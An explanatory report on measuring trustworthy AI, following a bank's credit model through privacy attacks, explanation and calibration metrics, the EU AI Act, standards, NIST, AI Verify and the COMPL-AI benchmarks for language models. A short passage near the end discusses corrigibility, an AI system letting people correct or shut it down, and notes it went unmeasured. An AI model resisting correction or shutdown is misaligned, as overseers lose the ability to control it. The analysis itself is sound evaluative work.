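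An attack can test a claim of differential privacy. Under ε-differential privacy, the share of members an attack flags can be at most e^ε times the share of non-members it flags. At ε = 1, an attack that flags 1 percent of non-members can flag at most 2.7 percent of members. The auditor's attack flagged 6 percent of members, which would cast serious doubt on a claim of ε = 1, although a larger sample would be wise because there were only ten false alarms. A failed attack would be much weaker evidence in favor of the claim, since a better attack may exist.

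*Information Theoretic Evaluation of Privacy-Leakage, Interpretability, and Transferability for Trustworthy AI* (Kumar, Moser and colleagues, 2021) instead measures leakage as mutual information, the average amount that released data reveal about private data. This average can be low even when a few people are badly exposed, whereas ε limits the exposure of every individual.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the bank to have a lawful basis for using borrowers' records, tell borrowers what the records are for, collect no more than it needs, delete what it no longer needs, and correct mistakes. It sets no value for ε. A bank could therefore train a model with ε = 0.1 on records it had no right to use. It could also handle every record lawfully and still release a model that reveals who its borrowers were. The GDPR and technical privacy measures overlap mainly on security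 and anonymity. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, and a successful membership attack is evidence that a model isn't anonymous.

Differential privacy is close to secrecy, one of the three meanings of privacy in van de Poel's health app. It doesn't give people control over their data or distinguish appropriate recipients from inappropriate ones. It also doesn't stop the bank from drawing conclusions about you from other people's data. If the model learns that people who move often tend to default, it will count frequent moves against you whether or not your record was in the training data.

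### The four parts of transparency

Transparency has at least four parts, and the bank could do well on any one of them while neglecting the others. *A Design Framework for operationalizing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025), for instance, puts under one heading the explanation of decisions, telling patients that they are dealing with an AI, and documenting data and decisions so that people can trace errors. In the bank, the parts might look like this:

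- Documentation is a written account of the model's data, design and known limits. A reviewer can count how many of the required items are present and correct.
- Disclosure means telling applicants that a model will score them. The bank can measure the share of applicants it told, or survey them to find out how many noticed.
- Traceability is the ability to reconstruct a decision, which the auditor in the previous section measured as the share of refusals that the bank could reproduce.
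- Explainability is the ability to give reasons for an output.

Explainability is the hardest of these to measure, since an explanation can exist, reach the applicant and still be wrong.

### Faithfulness, stability and complexity

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, sort the properties of explanations into three clusters: faithfulness, stability and complexity. They call the stability cluster "robustness", a term better kept for models. The faithfulness cluster has three parts. An explanation has no false positives if it names only features that influence the output, has no false negatives if it omits none of those features, and is complete if it covers the model's full rationale.

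Suppose that for applicants like the one with a 71 percent chance of repaying, the bank's trees together amount to a simple rule. The predicted chance of default starts at 10 percent. It rises by 15 points if the debt ratio is high or the income is low, and by the same 15 points if both are true. It rises by another 4 points if the applicant moved recently. All three conditions apply to our applicant, so the predicted chance of default is 29 percent, and the bank declines anyone above 20 percent.

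A tester can replace the applicant's features with those of a reference applicant who has none of these problems. To check for false positives, the tester replaces each named feature on its own and counts those that leave the prediction at 29 percent. To check for false negatives, the tester replaces each unnamed feature on its own and counts those that change the prediction. To check completeness, the tester replaces all the named features together and measures how much of the 19-point gap closes.

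The explanation "you moved recently" scores perfectly on both counts. Replacing the address lowers the prediction to 25 percent, while replacing only the debt ratio or only the income changes nothing, because the other still adds the 15 points. But the recent move accounts for only 4 of the 19 points, and an applicant with a settled address would still have been declined. "High debt ratio and low income" accounts for 15 of the 19 points, and replacing both would have led to approval. The one-at-a-time test nevertheless counts both features as false positives. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) proposes that an explanation should give zero importance only to features the model does not use. This rule is sound, but a tester who changes one feature at a time can be wrong about which features those are.

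Other metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted chance of default when the tester replaces the features named in the explanation with their reference values, and a larger drop is better. Sufficiency is the drop when the tester keeps those features and replaces all the others, and a smaller drop is better.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
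|---|---|---|
| High debt ratio | 29 − 29 = 0 | 29 − 25 = 4 |
| Moved recently | 29 − 25 = 4 | 29 − 14 = 15 |

The recent move is the more faithful explanation when measured by comprehensiveness, but the debt ratio is more faithful when measured by sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two metrics can disagree in this way, and that either can also disagree with infidelity. Infidelity applies to explanations that give each feature a number for its importance. The tester changes some features, uses the numbers to predict how much the score will change, and averages the squared errors. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) instead uses the correlation between importance and score changes. Doubling every importance value would not change the correlation but could make infidelity much worse.

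Shanklin and colleagues argue that these metrics conflict because it is usually unclear what an explanation means. "High debt ratio" could mean that the refusal depended on the debt ratio, which is false here, or that the debt ratio was enough for a refusal, which is true. The right reading depends on how the explanation will be used. American lenders must send declined applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision, partly so that applicants can improve their chances. Someone who paid off their debts after reading this notice would be declined again because of their income, so the notice would be misleading for that purpose. Choosing a reading to suit the use seems better than searching for one correct metric, though it requires the bank to say what its explanations are supposed to mean.

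Faithfulness metrics also disagree in practice. In tests on models that read documents, *DocXEval* (2026) found that some correlated moderately, while two showed no correlation with the others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree.

Explanation stability is easier to measure. The bank could make 100 copies of an application, change the income in each by up to 1 percent, keep the copies whose prediction stays the same, and count how often the main reason changes. It should also run the explanation method several times on the original application, since some methods involve chance. High stability is not enough by itself, because a program that gave "high debt ratio" as the main reason for every application would be perfectly stable.

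Complexity can be measured simply by counting the features an explanation names. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), the source of Sovrano and colleagues' scheme, points out that keeping complexity low often conflicts with faithfulness. A faithful explanation of a model with 200 features may need a long list, which few applicants would read. The scheme originally had a fourth property, homogeneity, which is whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people. An average faithfulness score could hide that the explanations for group B are much worse.

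None of these measurements involves an applicant. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that a good explanation should serve the recipient's purpose and fit their understanding. To test this, the bank would have to show its explanations to people and ask what they would do next.

### Accuracy and calibration

Reliability begins with accuracy, and an accuracy figure needs a margin of error. Suppose the bank tests its model on 400 past loans and gets 352 right, or 88 percent. The usual approximation for a 95 percent confidence interval is

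accuracy ± 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of loans)

which gives 88 ± 3.2 percentage points, or 84.8 to 91.2 percent. If the requirement is 85 percent accuracy, the measured figure is high enough, but the interval reaches just below 85, so the test doesn't quite establish that the model meets the requirement. With 40 loans the margin would be about 10 points, and to halve a margin the bank needs four times as many loans. Fairness metrics have the same problem, often in a worse form, because they divide the data into small groups. The 40 percent figure for group A rests on 20 bad payers, so its interval runs from about 19 to 61 percent. These intervals cover only the luck of the sample. They say nothing about a recession, which is a matter for robustness testing.

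A model can also be accurate and still give misleading probabilities. Calibration, the match between predicted chances and actual repayment rates, matters to a bank that sets its cut-off at 80 percent. A common metric for it is the expected calibration error (ECE). Like the bank's original metric, it compares the average prediction with the actual repayment rate in each band of predicted chances, but it averages the gaps, weighted by the number of loans, instead of taking the largest. Here is an invented example with 1,000 approved loans:

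| Predicted chance | Loans | Average prediction | Repaid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 87 percent | 200 | 84 percent | 76 percent | 8 points |
| 87 to 94 percent | 300 | 90 percent | 88 percent | 2 points |
| 94 to 100 percent | 500 | 96 percent | 97 percent | 1 point |

ECE = 0.2 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.7 points

The model passes with a threshold of 3 points, but it fails by the bank's original metric, with a gap of 8 points. That gap is in the worst place, just above the cut-off, where the bank is lending to people whose real chance of repaying is below 80 percent.

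The ECE also depends on the choice of bands. If the tester merged all three bands into one, the average prediction would be 91.8 percent and the repayment rate 90.1 percent, so the ECE would fall to 1.7 points. Merging bands can never raise the ECE, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Very narrow bands inflate the ECE, because chance alone produces gaps when each band holds only a few loans.

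A model with a low ECE can still be useless or unfair. If it gave every approved borrower in this sample a 90.1 percent chance of repaying, its ECE would be zero, but it could not distinguish a safe loan from a risky one. If it instead overestimated repayment by 5 points in group A and underestimated it by 5 points in group B, with equal numbers of loans from each group in every band, the errors would cancel and the overall ECE would be zero. The bank would find the problem only by calculating the ECE separately for each group.

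## How the EU, the United States and Singapore turn principles into technical requirements

The bank has so far chosen its own metrics and thresholds. The EU has tried to guide such choices with a binding law, and the United States and Singapore have tried to do so with voluntary frameworks. All three describe in some detail what a developer should examine, but none sets a threshold that a credit model must meet.

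### From the 2019 guidelines to Articles 9 to 15

The AI Act draws partly on the expert group's 2019 guidelines, and its recitals list the seven requirements as non-binding principles. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2024. Articles 9 to 15 contain the technical duties for high-risk systems, which cover, in order, risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and finally accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

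The AI Act covers some of the seven requirements more fully than others. Article 14 is about human oversight, and most of Article 15 is about technical robustness. Fairness has no article of its own, and the closest equivalent is a duty in Article 10 to examine data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against them. The Act leaves privacy mostly to the GDPR, and societal and environmental well-being mostly to voluntary codes of conduct.

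Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organization or person that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system. A bank that builds its own credit model is both, while a bank that buys one is usually only the deployer. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use. The Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list if they pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people, as a credit model does.

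### What the Act asks of the credit model

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation for the authorities before the model goes into service and to keep it up to date. An annex lists the contents, including the design choices, the training data, signed test reports, and the metrics used for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts. The provider must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system. No other requirement in the Act bears more directly on the choice between equalised odds and predictive parity. The bank can choose either, but it should be ready to justify its choice in writing.

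Article 13 requires the provider to make the model transparent enough for a deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions with it. The instructions must state the model's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also describe the model's technical ability to provide information that helps to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the article allows a model with no such ability. Because the instructions go to the bank, the article gives the declined applicant no information.

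Under Article 14, the provider must design the model so that people can oversee it effectively. The loan officer must be able to understand the model's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. A separate article requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The bank could test whether an officer is able to reverse a refusal, but Article 14 doesn't specify a way to measure whether officers do so when the model is wrong.

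Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the model's life. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the relevant metrics in the instructions. The model must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist attacks such as data poisoning, which the article places under cybersecurity and the 2019 guidelines placed under robustness. Article 15 does not specify any metrics. The bank in the previous section could declare an accuracy of 88 percent, but whether it must also disclose the 8-point calibration gap just above its cut-off depends on which metrics count as relevant.

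Only Article 86 addresses the declined applicant directly. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer must provide these explanations, so a bank that bought its model depends on what the supplier built in and documented under Article 13.

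### What a person refused credit can learn under the GDPR

The GDPR already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer wanted to know how the assessment worked.

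The Court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. A company can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

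The Court's suggestion is sensible but hard to follow. The applicant in the previous section had a debt ratio and an income that were each enough for a refusal. If the bank changes one feature at a time, it could truthfully report that no single change would have led to a loan, even though a lower debt ratio and a higher income together would have. The ruling doesn't settle which combinations a lender has to try.

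The GDPR right applies only to automated decisions. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as one if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 also covers decisions that a loan officer makes based on the score, but it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

### The new dates

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The requirements for credit scoring and the other listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

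Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment didn't postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. An applicant the bank declines before then would be wiser to rely on the GDPR.

A model already in service on 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. The amendment doesn't define a significant change for a model that the bank retrains every month. If new training data alone doesn't count, a bank could launch a model in November 2027 and keep it outside the Act for years. This gives lenders a reason to launch early and keep the design unchanged, even when a better one becomes available.

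One change in the amendment makes it easier to test for bias. To compare error rates between ethnic groups, the bank needs to know applicants' ethnic origin, which data protection law generally forbids it to process. The original Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this exception to deployers and to other AI systems. The bank must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be sufficient, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

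### How a standard acquires legal effect

The EU leaves much of the work of specifying what words such as "appropriate" require to standards bodies. The Commission first issues a standardisation request, which identifies the legal provisions that need supporting standards and sets deadlines. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, accepted the request for the AI Act and gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. The committee drafts the text, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. National standards bodies then comment and vote on the draft during the enquiry stage, and normally vote again on the final text.

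A published standard has no legal effect until the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews the standard to decide whether to cite it. Once it is cited, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal provisions it covers. This is called a presumption of conformity, and an authority that thinks the provider has still broken the law has to rebut it. A provider can instead use another method and justify it from scratch. For credit scoring, the Act lets providers assess their own conformity without an outside body, so the presumption would matter most if an authority later investigated the bank.

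The presumption of conformity covers only the legal provisions that the standard's clauses are matched to in an annex, usually called Annex ZA. Clause 5.2.1 of the draft on logging, part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, requires an AI system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its life cycle. Article 12 of the Act requires almost the same thing in almost the same words, so an annex row pairing the two would be accurate, but an engineer would learn little from it.

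The next clause requires the provider to choose a level of traceability by considering the possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The bank's own requirement, that an auditor can reproduce every refusal, is stricter, because logs might meet the draft's definition without allowing anyone to reproduce one applicant's 71 percent.

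### The standards in late 2026

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only one of the main standards for high-risk systems that has completed this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The standard's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The others are still drafts or projects, marked by the prefix "prEN".

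| Document | Subject | Main article | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published and cited |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft, sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft, sent to enquiry in May 2026; publication expected in May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
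| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Draft, with a British edition issued in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15 | Project opened in August 2026 |

The one finished standard is of little use to the bank. It covers quality management under Article 17, which is separate from the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and banks can meet most of Article 17's requirements by following the governance rules in financial services law. The Act provides no presumption of conformity with Article 86 for following a standard. Even when every draft is finished, no harmonised standard will define what counts as a clear and meaningful explanation for an applicant.

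The committee has moved transparency to Part 2 of the AI trustworthiness framework, as Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a fact sheet from Luxembourg, confirms. In March 2026, the Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still listed transparency with human oversight in Part 3. The German institute's entry for Part 2, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, has a summary that describes transparency but keeps the old title, "Accuracy and robustness". Accuracy now has its own Part 4. None of the new titles mentions robustness, and the scope for Part 4 in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* mentions only accuracy. Luxembourg's fact sheet lists an international series on robustness, ISO/IEC 24029, but that series covers neural networks, and the bank's model consists of decision trees.

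The delays led to shortcuts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes measures from October 2025 meant to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well at the enquiry would skip the final vote. Comments from that enquiry would be addressed only in the next version. A consumer group could therefore point out a serious gap in a draft, and the draft could still be published, and possibly cited, without a fix.

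Outsiders also have trouble finding out who writes the drafts. JTC 21 shares its minutes and list of participants only among the participants. The reason for this came up during an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission had cited data protection and copyright. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness in how these standards are developed. Her request seems reasonable, because companies that will have to comply with a standard have an interest in how strict it is, and the public can't judge their influence without knowing who took part.

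### Methods without thresholds

Even finished standards would not give the bank a pass mark. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that this is unavoidable for standards that apply to every sector, because AI is usually one component of a larger system and the harm from an error depends on the people and procedures around it. A miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that helps diagnose disease. A general standard can specify types of tests, records and processes, but no single error rate would suit both uses.

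They propose general standards that define the methods and sector profiles that fill in the numbers. A profile for hospital triage, for example, would take the general tests and add a minimum sensitivity (the share of sick patients the system identifies), a minimum specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and a requirement that the system's confidence estimates stay calibrated across demographic groups. A rail profile could use the same tests with different limits. They also list banking as a sector that could have a profile.

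The general layer of this scheme would cover reproducibility, which Bisconti and Galisai define as the stability of a measured property, not as identical outputs, because the same AI system can give different outputs on different runs. A laboratory would first fix the software versions and the random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's chance choices) and take a baseline measurement. It would then vary the conditions in controlled ways and report how much the result changes, with confidence intervals. Providers would also have to disclose the bands behind any calibration figure, which would expose a bank that had merged bands to lower its expected calibration error.

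The drafts confirm their description of general standards. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The bank's 3-point limit on its calibration gap would be one such criterion. The bank would choose the limit itself, but would have to justify it and set it before seeing the results.

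Their division between methods and thresholds works less well for fairness. Equalised odds and predictive parity are both methods of measurement, and the bank usually can't satisfy both, so requiring one in a general standard would settle the ethical decision. The profiles would therefore need to specify metrics as well as thresholds. Luxembourg's July fact sheet lists the committee's main projects, and none is a profile for credit. Until one exists, the bank will have to choose its own metrics and thresholds, perhaps with help from financial regulators. Researchers have tried to fill the same gap for language models with a set of benchmarks called COMPL-AI.

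### The NIST framework

American law has no general counterpart to Articles 9 to 15. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and applies to any sector. It sets out seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and four functions that describe what an organisation should do. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the system's context and risks, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers the response to the test results.

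The measure function connects the characteristics to tests. It has separate entries for validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, transparency and accountability, explanation, privacy, and fairness. Under the fairness entry, an organisation should evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but the entry does not specify a metric or a pass mark. The bank is in much the same position as under the European drafts, except that no authority will ask to see the documents because of the framework.

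The framework does have one rule that would improve any of these schemes, which is that organisations should document the risks and characteristics they will not or cannot measure. The bank would have to record that it doesn't know the error rates for the applicants it declined. Otherwise, a report with only the metrics the bank could calculate might give the impression that it had tested everything.

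NIST is revising the AI Risk Management Framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. "Fair, with harmful bias managed" is one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, so the revision could change how American organisations understand fairness testing, even though the framework never required a particular test.

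### AI Verify

Singapore went further towards supplying the tests. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority introduced AI Verify in 2022, then released the software as open source and set up a foundation to develop it in 2023. The framework has 11 principles. Three of them, fairness, explainability and robustness, have technical tests that run on the user's own model and data. The other eight, which include transparency, accountability, safety and human oversight, have only process checks, in which a company answers questions about what it does and points to documents as evidence. Project Moonshot, a separate toolkit for language models, followed in 2024.

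This division depends on what software can measure. A program can change an applicant's income and check whether the prediction changes, but it can't test whether a manager would overturn a refusal. So for accountability, the bank would state that a named officer handles complaints and attach the officer's job description. An auditor would learn more by submitting trial complaints than by reading these documents.

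AI Verify's original tests work on models that classify or predict from tables of data, so the bank could use them. The fairness test calculates error rates for each group and helps the user choose a metric. It doesn't set a pass mark, and the framework explicitly does not define ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is free of bias. The result covers only the people in the file the bank supplies, which may leave out everyone the bank turned away.

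The explainability test runs methods such as SHAP and gives the bank a chart to include in a report as a technical test result, but it doesn't measure how faithful the chart is to the model.

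## From the AI Act to benchmarks for language models

*COMPL-AI* is an open-source set of tests that connects the AI Act's principles to scores for large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. The Swiss university ETH Zurich, its spin-off LatticeFlow AI and the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT released it in October 2024, with results for 12 models. It has no official status, but according to INSAIT (2024), a European Commission spokesperson welcomed it as a first step in translating the Act into technical requirements.

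The framework can't test the bank's decision trees. But suppose the bank adds a language model that reads applicants' letters and payslips and extracts the income and debt figures the trees need. Its high-risk system would then include a language model, and the bank would want to know which model to choose.

### How the Act became 18 requirements

A recital in the Act lists seven principles but defines only six, leaving accountability undefined. The researchers searched the whole Act for duties on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models (models that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into their products). They interpreted each duty as a requirement for the model alone and grouped these requirements under terms that language model researchers already use. They then assigned each group to one of the six defined principles. The content of the requirements therefore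 comes mostly from the Act's articles, and the principles serve mainly as headings.

Using existing research terms is practical because many of them already have benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule). But it risks giving a word in the Act whatever meaning machine learning researchers happen to use.

Published counts of the requirements differ. ETH Zurich's *How law-abiding is AI?* gives 12, while MLOps Community's *Evaluate your LLM for Technical Compliance with COMPL-AI* (2024) gives 18. The researchers' own scheme has 18, and 12 of them have benchmarks. Four of the others are documents: a general description of the model, a summary of its evaluations, a summary of its risks, and a form for calculating its energy use and carbon emissions. The remaining two, corrigibility and explainability, have no test.

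| Principle | Requirements | Requirements with benchmarks | Benchmarks | Scores in 2024, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | 3 | 2 | 7 | 0.40 to 0.83 |
| Privacy and data governance | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Transparency | 8 | 4 | 9 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.58 to 0.68 |
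| Societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 27 | |

Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Many of the 18 "requirements", such as "robustness and predictability", name a property without specifying how much of it a model must have.

### From Article 15 to misspelled exam questions

Robustness is the clearest example of how the law was turned into tests. The researchers derived the requirement "robustness and predictability" from Article 15, which requires robustness, and another article, which requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models. They measure it with five benchmarks.

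One of the five uses 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The tester rewrites the questions in ten ways that should not affect the answer, for example by adding typing errors, filler words or extra spaces, or by switching to another dialect. The score is

min(1, accuracy on altered questions / accuracy on original questions)

averaged over the ten kinds of change. A model that falls from 80 to 76 percent scores 0.95. This is a sensible test for the bank's document reader, since applicants make spelling mistakes and a mistake shouldn't change anyone's recorded income.

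However, the ratio doesn't reflect how accurate the model was before the changes. A model that guesses at random gets about 25 percent of answers right both before and after, so it would score about 1. All 11 models that took this test in 2024 scored at least 0.94, so the results would hardly have helped the bank choose between them.

Two other benchmarks produced much larger differences between models by making changes that do affect the answer. Each prompt gives the model a passage, a question and the correct answer, followed by a slightly altered version whose correct answer is the opposite. On a version that asks whether film reviews are positive or negative, scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.985. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so Mistral-7B, which scored 0.12, was probably repeating the answer given in the prompt.

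The last two benchmarks test consistency. One has the model forecast quantities that cannot fall, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, and checks that its forecasts for later dates are higher. The other uses ChatGPT to look for contradictions in the model's descriptions of a topic.

All five are plausible readings of Article 15, but they measure different things, so their average can be hard to interpret. Llama 2-13B, for example, has an overall robustness score of 0.58, but it scored 0.94 on the altered exam questions and 0.25 on the altered yes-or-no questions.

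Missing tests make the averages even harder to compare. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.90 for robustness and Claude 3 Opus 0.81, but the researchers could run only the two consistency benchmarks on Claude. On those two, GPT-4 Turbo averages 0.825 and Claude 0.815, so nearly all of the 0.09 gap comes from benchmarks they could not run on Claude.

### Human oversight and corrigibility

The researchers derived no technical requirement from human oversight because, in their view, this principle concerns society and the deployed system, and so places no technical demands on the underlying model. This is partly right, since the bank has to appoint a competent loan officer and give that person the power to reverse a refusal, and no language model benchmark can check whether it has done so.

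But a model can make oversight easier or harder, for instance by flagging a payslip it can't read instead of inventing a figure. The researchers implicitly accept this when they cite Article 14, which covers human oversight, as a basis for their interpretability requirement. They could therefore have tested more than their empty row for oversight suggests.

Corrigibility has a weaker basis in the Act. The researchers take it from Article 7, which lists what the Commission must consider before adding a new use to the high-risk list. One factor is whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible". A refused loan is reversible, unlike an unnecessary amputation. In AI safety research, however, corrigibility usually means that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down, so a corrigible model could still contribute to an irreversible outcome.

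The researchers argue that providers should care about corrigibility because a system that lacks it could be classified as high-risk. That argument doesn't work for the bank, whose credit model is already on the high-risk list, and Article 7 imposes no duty on providers. This is the hardest substitution in COMPL-AI to defend, but it doesn't affect the scores because the researchers left corrigibility unmeasured. They did so because it has no clear technical definition or benchmark and depends heavily on the rest of the system. Article 14 would have been a better legal basis, since it requires that an overseer can intervene in a high-risk system or stop it. Corrigibility could then have filled the empty row for human oversight.

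### Explainability and interpretability

The researchers derived an explainability requirement from Article 13's clause on information that helps explain an output, but did not assign it a benchmark. They found no adequate tools for explaining what language models produce, and no rigorous way to measure how explainable an output is. They considered using the explanations that models give when prompted, but judged these too unreliable. ETH Zurich adds that the concept of explainability is unclear, which makes it almost impossible to evaluate.

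Leaving the requirement unmeasured was the right decision, since a poor test would have given providers a number to quote. But it also means that a model nobody can explain loses no points. The researchers treated watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify text as AI-generated, differently because they knew how to test a watermark but not an explanation. No model had a watermark they could test, so every model scored zero, which lowered its average.

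The researchers measured calibration in place of interpretability, a requirement they base on the duties to let deployers and overseers interpret a system's output. In one benchmark, the model answers a trivia question and then assesses whether its answer was correct. In the other, it identifies a film from a row of emojis, such as a princess, a shoe and a clock at midnight, and is scored on the probabilities it gives to the possible titles. Both scores are based on expected calibration error. The researchers argue that methods for looking inside language models don't yet scale well enough for realistic use, while calibration at least shows how far a person can trust the model's own assessments.

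That makes calibration a defensible measure of one part of interpretation. A loan officer who sees that the document reader assigns only 60 percent confidence to an income figure can check the payslip. But the confidence score doesn't show how the document reader arrived at the figure. Likewise, the bank's decision trees could be perfectly calibrated and the loan officer would still not know why an applicant scored 71 percent. The researchers acknowledge that their metrics miss other aspects of interpretability. "Calibration" would have been a better label, because a provider who sees only that GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.98 for "interpretability" could easily think that people understand how the model works.

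Traceability also has a different meaning in COMPL-AI, which bases it on a duty to mark AI-generated content rather than on reconstructing decisions. COMPL-AI tests for watermarks, which could show that a language model wrote a refusal letter but not which data led to the refusal.

### The 2024 scores and the current version

The 12 models are now long out of date, but their results show how much the ranking depended on how the researchers combined the scores. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average across the five scored principles, at 0.84, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 0.82. But PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported at the launch that Claude came first with an average of 0.89.

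Transparency scores look poor partly because every model got zero for watermarking, one of the four requirements measured, so none could score above 0.75. Privacy scores are artificially high. The researchers didn't know what was in most models' training data, so they tested whether the models would complete email addresses taken from a public collection of text. Every model passed. The researchers consider this test largely ineffective, but it still counts towards the overall score. Without the privacy principle, GPT-4 Turbo's overall score would fall from 0.84 to 0.80 and Mistral-7B's from 0.72 to 0.66.

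The fairness scores have a more serious problem. In one benchmark, the model receives more than ten facts about a person and predicts whether that person earns more than a certain amount. The score is one minus the average of two gaps between men and women, one for demographic parity and one for equalised odds. Even a perfectly accurate model loses points when base rates differ, because it then violates demographic parity. For the bank's groups A and B, a perfect credit model would score 0.85, while a model that refused everyone would score 1. Yi-34B and Mistral-7B both scored 1.00. The researchers didn't report accuracy on this task because they measure capability elsewhere, so readers can't tell whether these two models were fair or gave everyone the same answer.

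The other fairness benchmark measures how much a model's list of 20 film recommendations changes when the prompt includes a detail about the user, such as religion. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.88 on the income task and 0.13 on the film task, for an average of 0.50. INSAIT's report that many models scored only around 50 percent on fairness was based on averages like this one.

ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have since rebuilt the software on Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, but as of March 2026 they described the update as still in progress. They listed 27 benchmarks under nine requirements, with none for privacy, copyright, watermarks or human oversight. Nine of the 27 measured general capabilities, up from five in the original set, even though one of their main conclusions in 2024 was that developers focused too much on capabilities. They still listed calibration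 under "interpretability".

The partners warn against comparing scores from the two versions, and they don't appear to have published results for the new one. Their public leaderboard is for the first version. In September 2025, the file history of LatticeFlow AI's *compl-ai-board* showed no changes in the previous nine months.

### What a score without a threshold can tell a provider

A provider can use COMPL-AI to compare models on the same tests, or to check whether a new version is worse than the last. For example, LatticeFlow AI tested two small models distilled from DeepSeek R1 (trained to imitate it) alongside the models they were built on. The distilled models ranked last on the leaderboard for cybersecurity, which is a useful warning for anyone planning to use them, even without a pass mark.

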